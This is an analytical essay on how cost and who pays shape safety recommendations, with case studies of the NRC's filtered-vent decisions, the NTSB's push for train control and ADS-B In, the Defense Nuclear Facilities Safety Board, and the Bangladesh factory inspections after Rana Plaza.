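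The group's Paul Gunter accused the Commission of denying the public protection to save the industry money, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013). The vote doesn't establish that motive. The vent that the Commission approved also failed the numerical test, by $1.25 million per reactor, and the Commission justified it partly on grounds of defence in depth, according to a later NRC table. A commissioner could consistently think defence in depth was worth $1.25 million per reactor and doubt it was worth $14.8 million.

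A requirement's category mattered as much as its cost. The Commission had ordered the original vents in 2012 as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not apply a cost test to them. Those vents were meant to help prevent the fuel from melting. The upgrade and the filter dealt with the consequences of melting, and the staff analysed them as improvements beyond adequate protection, which meant counting the owners' costs.

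### The staff change their advice

By June 2015 the staff no longer recommended filters. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015) proposed a rule that would make the 2013 vent order permanent and require owners to be able to pump in water from outside after the fuel melts.

The change had good technical reasons behind it. A more detailed analysis gave a lower chance of fuel damage from a long power cut. Water could cool the molten fuel and stop it from melting through the containment wall, whereas a filter does little if radioactive material escapes by another route. Owners were already planning to add water in response to the 2013 order, so requiring it would cost them little more.

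In 2015 the filter also failed at a different stage. Senior managers had accepted in 2012 that it could be a substantial safety improvement and let it proceed to the comparison of costs and benefits. The staff now concluded that it wasn't substantial enough, because an individual's risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. That goal covers deaths but not the loss of people's homes and land, and the staff still found that filters would leave less land uninhabitable. Most countries that required filters had apparently been satisfied that they would reduce the harm from an accident, while the NRC also considered how unlikely the accident was.

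Satorius wrote that the qualitative arguments of 2012 were still valid, but that the staff could now consider them in light of new analysis and "recent Commission decisions". One of those decisions, in March 2015, was about how staff should use qualitative factors. Most of the NRC's analyses used such factors. In the paper that led to the decision, Satorius had defended using them but conceded that the lack of guidance made the practice look arbitrary.

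In 2013 the test affected only the Commission's decision, but by 2015 the staff cited the Commission's earlier decisions among their reasons for changing their advice. This resembles anticipatory filtering, except that the staff were responding to the Commission, which decides, rather than to the plant owners, who pay. They also kept the filter on the option list and published its advantages. The new engineering evidence might have led them to the same conclusion anyway, and the paper doesn't show how much each reason counted. In written answers that year, the NRC (2015) said the staff were still using qualitative arguments, alongside quantitative ones, for another proposed rule, on standards for plants' safety systems.

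In August 2015 the Commission rejected even the cheaper rule. It told the staff to stop working on the rule, according to *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Kearney, 2017), a repost of what appears to be an NRC page. The office of Senator Markey (2015), who had campaigned for filters, reported that the vote was 3–1 and that the Commission wouldn't seek public comment on the question.

### Recommendations that never reach the commissioners

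Staff who learn which proposals will fail may drop some before writing a paper, so earlier drafts are more likely than the published record to show what was dropped. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety saw a draft of the 2012 paper, and internal review then changed the name and description of the performance-standard option. The staff say the general proposal stayed the same. The filter also stayed in the paper, but staff were probably least likely to drop an expensive remedy from a paper written soon after Fukushima, with Congress watching.

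A decision about spent fuel is more ambiguous. In November 2013, eight months after the filter vote, the staff advised that further study was unlikely to justify making owners move used fuel from cooling pools into dry storage more quickly. The Commission agreed. Satorius later compared the small safety benefit of faster transfers with that of filters. The staff may have applied the same standard to both, or they may have learned from the filter vote that the Commission would refuse such a requirement.

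Researchers could count how often the staff recommended requirements despite unfavourable cost-benefit figures before and after the 2013 vote. They could start with the list in Satorius's 2014 paper of NRC actions since 1998 in which qualitative factors supported the staff's recommendation. But a fall in the count could mean either that staff were withholding good proposals or that they had stopped making poor ones. Researchers would need drafts, interviews or records of internal disagreement about particular hazards to tell which.

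### Value for money and rare disasters

The case for the test is strongest when assessors treat other people's money as free, as did the surveyors who demanded needless work on English blocks of flats. NRC engineers are in a somewhat similar position. The backfit rule requires staff to show what an improvement would achieve, which, according to draft NRC guidelines, brings discipline, predictability and the best use of both the NRC's and the owners' resources.

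Using the same dollar values for every proposal also helps direct money where it prevents the most harm. The filter was estimated to cost about $98,000 for each person-rem averted, even after subtracting the property losses it would prevent. This was almost 50 times the NRC's standard value. If the estimates were right, owners could have bought much more safety with the same money elsewhere, though the rule doesn't require this. The US aviation regulator must also weigh costs against benefits when making safety rules.

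The main objection is that the estimates may be badly wrong. Nobody can observe a rate of one accident in 50,000 years, and relatively few of the risk studies available in 2012 covered external events such as earthquakes. The 2015 analysis included earthquakes but left out sabotage and terrorism.

The cost of an accident is also very uncertain. Damage outside the plant was $850 million in one of the staff's simulations and $33 billion in a more pessimistic one. If a filter prevented all of the larger loss, the property benefit would rise from $600,000 to $11.6 million per reactor. Adding the staff's pessimistic estimate of the radiation dose brings the total benefit to about $14.8 million, close to the filter's estimated cost of $16.1 million. However, some of the people the staff consulted thought a filter could cost $30 million to $45 million.

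The test also tends to give costs more weight than benefits, because engineers can estimate the price of a pump or filter more easily than the value of an extra barrier. Qualitative factors are supposed to correct for this, but commissioners can easily dismiss them because they have no fixed weight. The NRC's later *Qualitative Factors Assessment Methodology* gives staff guidance on using them more clearly and consistently. This should make recommendations easier to compare, even if commissioners still disagree about what defence in depth is worth.

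Plant owners wouldn't bear all the losses that the NRC's formula counts. In 2012, about $12 billion of insurance was available for a major American nuclear accident. Beyond that, the government would have had to increase the utilities' liability or contribute public money. The formula counts losses regardless of who bears them, so it doesn't favour the owner in this respect. But an owner deciding voluntarily would have less reason to buy a filter than the formula implies, which makes the NRC's decision more important.

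### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale (NRC, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the order gave the NRC 9 months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. As of mid-July 2026, the text of the backfit rule had not changed since its July 2024 amendment.

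That could change under a 553-page reactor licensing package that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026. It would revise several sets of regulations, including Part 50, which contains the backfit rule. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The executive order also calls for stringent thresholds for design changes during reactor construction, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

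Another part of the order could change the results of the cost test without changing the backfit rule. According to Pillsbury (2026), it directs the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Most of the cancer risk in the 2015 filter analysis came from low doses over a long period. If the NRC stopped counting such doses, it would calculate smaller benefits from reducing them. This would hardly matter for the filter, because the entire public dose accounted for only $290,000 of the $1.3 million benefit in 2012. But it could determine whether a cheaper fix passes the test if the main benefit of that fix is a lower dose.

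The NRC is also losing the people who do these analyses. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff turnover and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff. Under the backfit rule, the NRC must prove that an improvement is worthwhile, so with fewer analysts, some proposals may fail because nobody has time to do the calculations.

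It may also become harder to find out what staff wanted to recommend. ANS's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reports that the NRC has overhauled its Differing Views Program, which lets employees record disagreements. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that new rules for contested licensing hearings formally exclude non-public drafts and some internal communications from the documents that participants must disclose. The rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. These hearings are separate from backfit decisions, but a dropped recommendation would be most likely to appear in drafts and internal messages.

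## Two US boards that recommend without paying

The NRC's staff had to show that most of their proposals were worth the cost. Two other American bodies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can recommend fixes without showing this. Congress funds both boards, so they don't depend on fees from the party that would pay for a fix. However, they can't order anyone to carry out what they recommend.

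### How the transportation board gets an answer

The NTSB investigates accidents and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent the next one, such as a regulator, a company or a branch of the armed forces. It controls its own investigations. Companies involved in an accident supply experts for the fact-finding and can submit their own conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the recommendations. Regulators usually have to justify the cost of a new rule, so the NTSB can properly recommend a device whose cost a regulator couldn't justify.

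Section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, requires the Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the aviation and railway regulators, to respond to NTSB recommendations. The Secretary must tell the NTSB in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse, and must give reasons for a refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the recommendations, and the NTSB sends Congress its comments on that report, according to FindLaw's copy of section 1135. The section doesn't cover private railways or the Army, so the NTSB can only ask them to reply.

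While a recommendation is open, the NTSB then classes each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. When it closes the recommendation, the usual labels are "acceptable action", "acceptable alternate action", "exceeds recommended action" and "unacceptable action". The "alternate" label lets a recipient achieve the same safety aim more cheaply, without the NTSB having to guess beforehand what the recipient can afford. The NTSB can still class a regulator's response as unacceptable if the regulator refuses because the cost test rules out the remedy.

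### Decades of asking for automatic brakes

The longest test of this arrangement concerned positive train control, a system that tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB then asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the railway regulator, to study automatic train control. The NTSB kept returning to the subject and in 1990 put the technology on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements.

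The FRA supported development of the technology but did not require it across the network. In 2004 it told Congress that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and about five weeks later President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain very toxic chemicals.

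The FRA still had to estimate the costs and benefits of the rule that put this law into effect. Its January 2010 estimates covered 20 years:

| Discount rate | Cost | Safety benefit | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million | about $22 |
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million | about $20 |

In the earlier model, an assessor would recommend the system only if λ, the weight on the payer's cost, were below about 0.05. The filter that the NRC's commissioners declined to order cost about $12 per dollar of benefit, which is less than the system that Congress required. The FRA's main figures left out possible business benefits, such as running trains closer together, because the railways and the system's supporters disagreed about whether they existed.

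The Department of Transportation then valued a prevented death at about $6 million, so the deaths at Chatsworth counted as $150 million. Preventing that many deaths every year for 20 years would be worth about $1.6 billion at a 7% discount rate, a sixth of the system's cost. Preventing injuries and damage would add to this, but even if accidents had been that frequent, the regulator could hardly have justified the system by its usual cost-benefit test.

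The railways missed the 2015 deadline. Congress extended it to 2018, and to 2020 for railways that met certain conditions. In December 2020 the FRA announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of route that needed it. By then the NTSB had counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, in which about 300 people died.

Cost led the recipient of the NTSB's advice to delay positive train control for decades, but it did not delay the advice. When Congress wanted to act, it already had a specific remedy and a long list of relevant accidents. Somebody should still assess whether positive train control was a good use of $10 billion, because the NTSB never had to consider what else the railways could have done with the money.

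### The midair collision near Washington

A similar argument has been going on about aircraft. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's location, while ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn the crew about nearby traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires ADS-B Out in much of the country's controlled airspace. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In as well, but the FAA has not done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

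On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's collision warning system worked, but it is designed not to give manoeuvring instructions at low altitude. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that in the NTSB's modelling, a system using ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The crew had 19 seconds, according to the pilots' union. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, which also covered helicopter routes, air traffic control and the FAA's oversight.

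In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* reports that the bill then stalled in the House over the price of the equipment. Sam Graves, chair of the House transportation committee, wanted relief for general aviation, which includes most private flying. Senator Jerry Moran replied that the expense would be inconsequential if there were another crash. The Defense Department also objected, citing unresolved budgetary burdens and security risks. In February 2026 the bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure.

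House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB published a table comparing it and the ROTOR Act with the board's own recommendation for five categories of airspace. The ROTOR Act required ADS-B In for all five, and the early version of the ALERT Act required it for none. When a newspaper reported that the NTSB supported the ALERT Act, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called this "flat-out wrong" (quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, 2026).

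The House committee then amended the bill, and Homendy said it now addressed all 50 recommendations. The pilots' union still objected that it didn't require ADS-B In, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* (2026). A private pilots' association read the amended bill as requiring ADS-B In while letting its members use cheaper portable units. The House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026).

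The bill had changed by the time Homendy changed her position, so she may not have been softening under pressure. The concessions on cost went into the legislation, while the NTSB's recommendation remained on record, so anyone could compare it with what Congress was willing to pass. If investigators had exempted small aircraft in their own draft because owners would complain, Congress might never have discussed whether the exemption was safe.

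On 17 November 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In. The requirement would apply to airliners, business jets and private aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is already mandatory. The Senate's bill allows cheaper alternatives, including portable receivers, for most private aircraft under 12,500 pounds. Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reported the next day that the military provisions were still under negotiation. At the start of December, both chambers still had to approve the final text. The NTSB had first asked for the equipment 18 years earlier.

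### Does counting acceptances tempt the board?

The NTSB has often said that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. Such a figure naturally appeals to a body that can't enforce its advice, because it suggests that people listen. But the NTSB, like the British select committees, could raise its acceptance rate by asking for less.

The acceptance rate also depends on which recommendations the NTSB counts. Suppose it issues 100 recommendations, closes 70 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, and leaves 15 in dispute for years. The rate is 82% if it counts only closed recommendations and 70% if it counts all of them. A board that cared about its rate could keep it high by leaving its most expensive recommendations open indefinitely, without withdrawing or softening any of them.

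Anticipatory filtering could also show up in a recommendation's wording, because a regulator can agree to an evaluation far more easily than to new equipment. In one of its 2026 recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether the newest collision avoidance system could safely give warnings at lower altitudes. The NTSB had a good technical reason to ask for a study first, since false alarms close to the ground could be dangerous. Evidence of this kind of filtering would have to come from cases where the investigators already knew the answer and asked for a study anyway.

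The NTSB repeatedly asked for train control and ADS-B In, knowing that the regulator considered them too expensive, which counts against the idea that it avoids refusals. It has also accepted refusals on less famous matters. According to an old FAA fact sheet reported by FLYING, the NTSB wanted mandatory crash-resistant recorders and a compulsory safety management programme. The FAA instead polled operators about voluntary data monitoring and offered a voluntary safety management programme.

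These are all recommendations the NTSB issued, though, so any it dropped beforehand would be missing. A deadly crash also gives the NTSB public support it lacks after a minor derailment, so its boldest requests may not be typical. Staff drafts might show whether it drops proposals for expensive equipment more often than proposals for cheap training, particularly when the recipient has refused something similar before.

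### A board that advises one payer

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board ("the defence board" below) sends its recommendations only to the Department of Energy, which owns the sites where contractors make and dismantle nuclear weapons, sets the safety rules there, and pays for repairs from its own budget. Congress created the board in 1988 because it doubted that the department could both produce weapons and oversee itself. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 sites but cannot make rules or impose penalties.

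It does have an unusually elaborate response duty, in section 2286d of title 42, the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

- The board sends the Energy Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final recommendation, with its findings and analysis, and the Secretary may comment.
- The board publishes the final recommendation, with any related letters from the Secretary, and invites public comment.
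- The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can allow 45 more. The reply is public too.
- If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then makes a final decision within 30 days, publishes the reasons and reports them to committees in Congress.
- For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department writes an implementation plan and has a year to complete it, or must explain the delay to the committees.

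If there is an imminent or severe threat to public health, the President decides instead of the Secretary. Classified material stays secret throughout.

Congress added the draft stage in January 2013. It helps the board avoid technical mistakes, but it also lets the payer object before the recommendation is final. The Secretary's comments should become public with the final version, which is a useful safeguard. But the law doesn't expressly require the board to publish the draft, so outsiders may see the objection without seeing exactly what the board first proposed.

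### How the defence board considers cost

The defence board has no cost test like the NRC's, but the law requires it to consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible. When Congress asked in 2013 what this meant in practice, the chairman, Peter Winokur, sent a report explaining that the board compares the rough costs of different approaches but uses no cost-benefit formula (Winokur, 2013). Its recommendations are supposed to concern what is necessary for adequate protection. Courts have held that cost can't lower that standard, and the NRC's backfit rule also has an exception for adequate protection. If the Secretary thinks a measure is too burdensome, the Secretary has to show that it is.

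A 1987 Senate report gave the example of an old reactor with only a few years left that would cost $500 million to make safe, when a new one would cost $1 billion. The board could describe the repairs but recommend closing the reactor and speeding up its replacement, so cost would affect the remedy but not the standard of safety.

The board followed this approach at Building 235-F, a disused plutonium building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Better fire and ventilation systems could have protected people, but the building had no further use and someone would probably have to remove the plutonium eventually. In 2012 the board therefore recommended cheap immediate steps, such as clearing out combustible material and disconnecting unneeded electrical equipment, followed by removing or immobilising the contamination. Any sensible assessor might have recommended the same steps, regardless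 of who was paying.

A second recommendation that year is harder to judge. Radioactive waste in tanks at Hanford, in Washington state, gives off flammable gas, and ventilation keeps it from building up. The board wanted reliable ventilation but, according to Winokur, was "sensitive to the costs of recommending extensive upgrades". It asked for better monitoring of the airflow and proper maintenance and testing of the existing fans. The tanks may have needed nothing more, or the board may have held back because of the cost. Winokur doesn't say whether it would have recommended more to a richer department.

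In most cases the board avoids the problem by leaving the method to the Secretary. Only 10 of its first 57 recommendations called for specific physical actions; the other 47 dealt with safety programmes and similar matters. This is reasonable, since the department knows its facilities and can estimate costs far better than the board. But it also lets a Secretary accept the aim of a recommendation and postpone the argument about money.

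Winokur told Congress that Secretaries had accepted all 57 recommendations in whole or in part, and had never based a partial refusal on feasibility. He offered this record as proof that the board had considered feasibility properly, but accepting a recommendation did not mean acting on it. In February 2011, the department promised to restore the Hanford ventilation to a higher safety status, then made so little progress that the board issued its formal recommendation the next year.

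### The budget clause

Section 2286d also covers fixes the department can't afford. If the Secretary finds that carrying out a recommendation is "impracticable because of budgetary considerations", or that it would interfere with the required stockpile of nuclear weapons, the Secretary must report this to the President and to committees in Congress. In principle this is a good arrangement, because the board can recommend what safety requires, and if the department says it can't afford the work, the people who set its budget find out.

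The department appears never to have used the budget clause. It came closest in about 2000, in a dispute over plutonium and other radioactive materials left in the production line after the Cold War. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had recommended in 1994 that the department convert them to more stable forms. The board raised the issue again almost six years later in *Recommendation 2000–1* (2000). The department blamed the delays on poor contractor plans, immature technology and ageing buildings. It acknowledged budget shortfalls but said they had not made the work impracticable, so it had no reason to notify the President and Congress.

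In July 2000 the board accepted parts of the department's new plan and rejected parts of its response (Conway, 2000). By September the department had replied that the remaining disagreement was about the schedule at Savannah River (Department of Energy, 2000).

So a shortage of money can slow down a fix for years without triggering the clause. The Secretary decides whether the threshold has been reached, and if so must tell the President, in effect, that the administration's budget is too small for nuclear safety. Accepting the recommendation and falling behind is much easier. A project that takes longer than a year still requires a report to Congress, but that report can give any reason for the delay. The clause probably does discourage the department from openly refusing a fix because of its cost, but it doesn't make the department find the money and may encourage it to give other explanations.

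After Winokur's report, the first clear refusal that tested the wider process was over Recommendation 2019-2. The board had warned that an accident at Savannah River's tritium facilities could expose many workers to very high, possibly fatal doses of radiation. The Secretary published a final decision in June 2020 (Department of Energy, 2020), which the board describes as a rejection. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reports that the board feared the department had refused because most of the people at risk were its own employees and contractors. The department avoided the legal question this raised in its report to Congress. The process made the disagreement public, and the board could follow it up. In 2023, the board began requiring yearly reports on improvements at the site.

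### The defence board in 2026

The duty to respond matters only if the board can make recommendations. The board lost its quorum of three members in January 2025 and has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. Its formal recommendations were never binding either, but the Secretary must reply to them publicly. The board last issued a formal recommendation in January 2024.

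Money isn't the main difficulty. ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reports that Congress gave the board $42 million for fiscal 2026 and that the White House has asked for $45 million for 2027, partly because of increased weapons work. The staff still inspect sites and write to the department, which can work well when they find a problem early. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) gives the example of cast-iron pipe fittings, which can break in an earthquake and disable a fire-suppression system. After the staff asked about the fittings, contractors removed them from the design of a new plutonium plant, before anyone had to pay to replace them.

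But the board's staff need to see the plans. On 10 July 2026 Lee told Congress that the board was facing the most significant access problems in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). In six months the department had explicitly denied eight requests, answered three of the board's reporting requirements, and completed none of the outstanding commitments in its implementation plans. It also missed the April deadline for the yearly report on the tritium facilities.

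One of the eight denials covers meetings where officials decide which buildings and safety systems to upgrade first. The board's staff had observed these meetings for a decade. The department now says they are "pre-decisional" and mostly concern facilities outside the board's remit. That may be true of much of the agenda, but the board can no longer watch the department, which pays for the upgrades, choose between safety work and everything else it wants to build. If an upgrade drops down the list because of its price, the board may learn of the delay but not the reason.

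The Department of Energy gives a more favourable account of the previous fiscal year, which ended in September 2025. It says it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and answered 13 reporting requirements. The restrictions seem to have tightened since then. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (November 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site, including access to unredacted reports and schedules of highly hazardous work.

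### When the payer is a government

Giving the defence board power to issue orders might not solve the problem, because regulators who already have such powers tend to be less successful with governments than with companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), compared publicly and privately owned facilities under two American environmental laws. It covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

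Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the air pollution rules and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 29% more likely to break the monitoring rules. Regulators were nevertheless more lenient with the public facilities. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were 20% less likely to be fined, though only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

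Konisky and Teodoro suggest that governments and companies respond differently to costs. A city that needs a new water treatment plant may have to raise taxes or water bills, which voters dislike, and it can't shut down or move away as a company could. City officials can also complain to other politicians about the regulator. A fine is less of a threat when taxpayers or customers will pay it, and it takes money that the city could have spent on repairs.

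The study measures violations and enforcement, not what inspectors recommend. An inspector may recommend the same new filter to a public utility and a private one, and the difference between them may arise only when the regulator decides whether to punish them for not installing it. Owners also weren't randomly assigned to facilities, so public plants may differ in ways that the comparison doesn't capture. The Energy Department is an extreme case because a fine from another federal agency would only move public money around, and the weapons site would still need its repairs.

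## Factory inspections in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a nine-storey building with five garment factories inside, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,138 people. Nearly all the brands that bought from these factories already had standards for suppliers, and used their own staff or outside firms to check that suppliers met them, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020). After the collapse, a group of mostly European clothing brands promised, before any inspector had visited, to make repairs affordable for their suppliers, whereas neither of the American boards could count on anyone to pay for what it recommended.

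### Audits that left out the building

Brands mostly relied on social audits, which cover things like child labour, working hours and fire exits. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland carried out one at Phantom Apparel, a factory in Rana Plaza, a few months before the collapse. According to *More for show than safety*, by the human rights organisation ECCHR, a member of a retailers' auditing scheme commissioned the audit. TÜV Rheinland's task didn't include assessing the building's structural integrity, but its report described the construction quality as good.

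The Canadian retailer Loblaws hired Bureau Veritas to audit the site in 2011 and 2012. Both times Loblaws chose a "basic social audit" that didn't cover the structure or compliance with building codes, according to *Das v George Weston*, a summary of the later lawsuit.

In both cases the buyer commissioned the audit, while the factory would normally have had to pay for repairs. The buyers may have ordered a standard audit without any wish to avoid bad news. But an auditor who isn't asked to examine a building's structure is unlikely to recommend strengthening it.

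The narrow scope also protected the auditor, Bureau Veritas, from liability. In 2018 an Ontario appeal court upheld the dismissal of a claim on behalf of the victims. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* explains that Bureau Veritas owed them no duty to check the structure because it had never undertaken to do so. An auditor with a narrow enough contract therefore has less reason to fear being sued than the English surveyors who demanded too much work because they feared lawsuits over dangerous walls.

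Even an accurate finding might not have led to repairs. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, brands enforced price, volume, delivery dates and quality by contract, but treated codes of conduct and audits as separate from the contract. A factory could probably lose an order more easily for delivering late than for blocking a fire exit.

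### Who paid the auditor

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, tested whether what auditors report depends on who pays for the audit. They used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory to remove lasting differences between factories, such as industry, and adjusted for the auditors' training and the number of earlier audits.

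Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5). The factory presumably had to correct the violations whoever paid for the audit, so this is evidence about who pays the assessor, not who pays for the fix.

The effect is much smaller than in the Gujarat experiment, which also stopped factories from choosing their auditors and added checks on accuracy. In the supply-chain data, brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Brands seem likely to have usually chosen the auditing company too. If so, the 8% is roughly the effect of factories paying for audits when they can't pick a lenient firm. Short and colleagues also couldn't observe the true number of violations, so auditors may have missed many regardless of who paid.

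The makeup of the team had about as strong an influence. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, and mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams.

For Rana Plaza, what the auditors checked matters more than how independent they were. Their checklist had 28 health and safety items, covering emergency preparedness, fire safety, toilets and the work floor, but no category for the building's structure. Even a fully independent auditor could have given a good score to a building that was about to collapse.

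### How the Accord worked

The brands and two global union federations signed the five-year *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) about three weeks after the collapse. A steering committee chose and paid a chief safety inspector, who couldn't also work for a brand, union or factory. The brands and the unions each had up to three members on the committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) provided a neutral chair. The committee couldn't interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

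The brands funded the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factory owners had seats only on an advisory board. So the brands paid for the inspections, but no single brand could choose a lenient inspector or leave the structure out. The process went as follows:

1. Each brand listed its suppliers, and the chief inspector's staff inspected them. A brand could contribute its own audits, but these didn't replace the Accord's inspection.
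2. The chief inspector wrote a report within two weeks and sent it to the factory's managers, workers' representatives, the brands and the committee. If there was a severe and imminent danger, the inspector had to warn them immediately.
3. Within six weeks, the inspector published the report with the factory's repair plan, if it had one.
4. The brands had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. If it closed for the work, they also had to make it keep paying its workers for up to six months.
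5. Inspectors returned to verify the repairs, and a factory completed its plan only when it passed a final inspection.
6. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands sent a notice, then a warning, and finally stopped buying from it.

The unions could also bring a complaint against a brand that broke its own promises. The committee ruled first, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, which courts in the brand's home country could enforce.

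### Promising the money before the inspection

One of those promises required the brands to negotiate terms with their main suppliers that made it "financially feasible" to carry out whatever repairs the inspector required. They could do this through prices, loans, joint investments, donor money or direct payment. They also had to keep their orders at a similar level for the first two years, as long as the business remained viable and the factory met its obligations. The promise covered suppliers that together made at least 65% of each brand's clothes in Bangladesh. Smaller or occasional suppliers were covered only if a first inspection found them to be high-risk.

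If the brands agree before an inspection to make repairs affordable, the inspector should be less likely to leave out expensive ones. The inspector doesn't have to guess what the factory can pay, and the brands can't reject a sprinkler system after seeing the price.

But the Accord didn't specify how brands that shared a factory should divide the cost of repairs. Suppose the repairs cost $300,000 and three brands each buy a fifth of the factory's output. If each pays in proportion, they cover $180,000 and the owner must find the other $120,000. A brand that pays nothing gets an equally safe supplier if the others pay, so each has a reason to wait.

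It is hard to tell whether the promise changed the inspectors' recommendations, because the Accord also changed who appointed them, what they examined, who saw their reports and what happened to factories that ignored them. Inspectors were supposed to visit every factory within two years, but the Accord launched its direct financial support programme only as it entered its final year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. Inspectors had presumably written most of the original reports by then, so money from the programme can't explain their recommendations, although the promise might have influenced them.

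### The Alliance and the government programme

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mainly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Paton (2021), in *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end*, calls it "less-constraining" than the Accord. The Alliance also inspected structures, wiring and fire safety, and gave each factory a repair plan, technical advice and access to low-cost loans, as Just Style reported. The government ran its own programme, with ILO support, for export factories outside both groups.

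By October 2018, the Accord's inspectors had identified more than 122,000 violations and confirmed repairs for about 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. The Alliance reported that November that 93% of its repairs were complete, and 90% of those most critical to saving lives, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). Comparable figures for the government programme are hard to find.

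| | Accord | Alliance | Government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversaw the inspectors | Brands and unions, with an ILO chair | A group of buyers | The government, with ILO support |
| Who funded the inspections | Brands | Buyers | Public bodies |
| Help with repair costs | Brands had to make repairs feasible | Low-cost loans | No equivalent promise from brands |
| Hazards found | Over 122,000 | – | – |
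| Share repaired in late 2018 | About 90% | 93% | – |

The Accord's stricter rules may have made a difference even though the repair rates were similar, because a repair rate, like an acceptance rate, depends on what the inspectors put on the list. It can also count unlocking a door and installing a sprinkler system as one repair each, so a programme can have a high repair rate while most of its factories still have serious work to do. After four years, only 79 factories in the Accord and Alliance, about 3.5% of those that had started repairs, had passed their final inspections, according to NYU Stern (2017).

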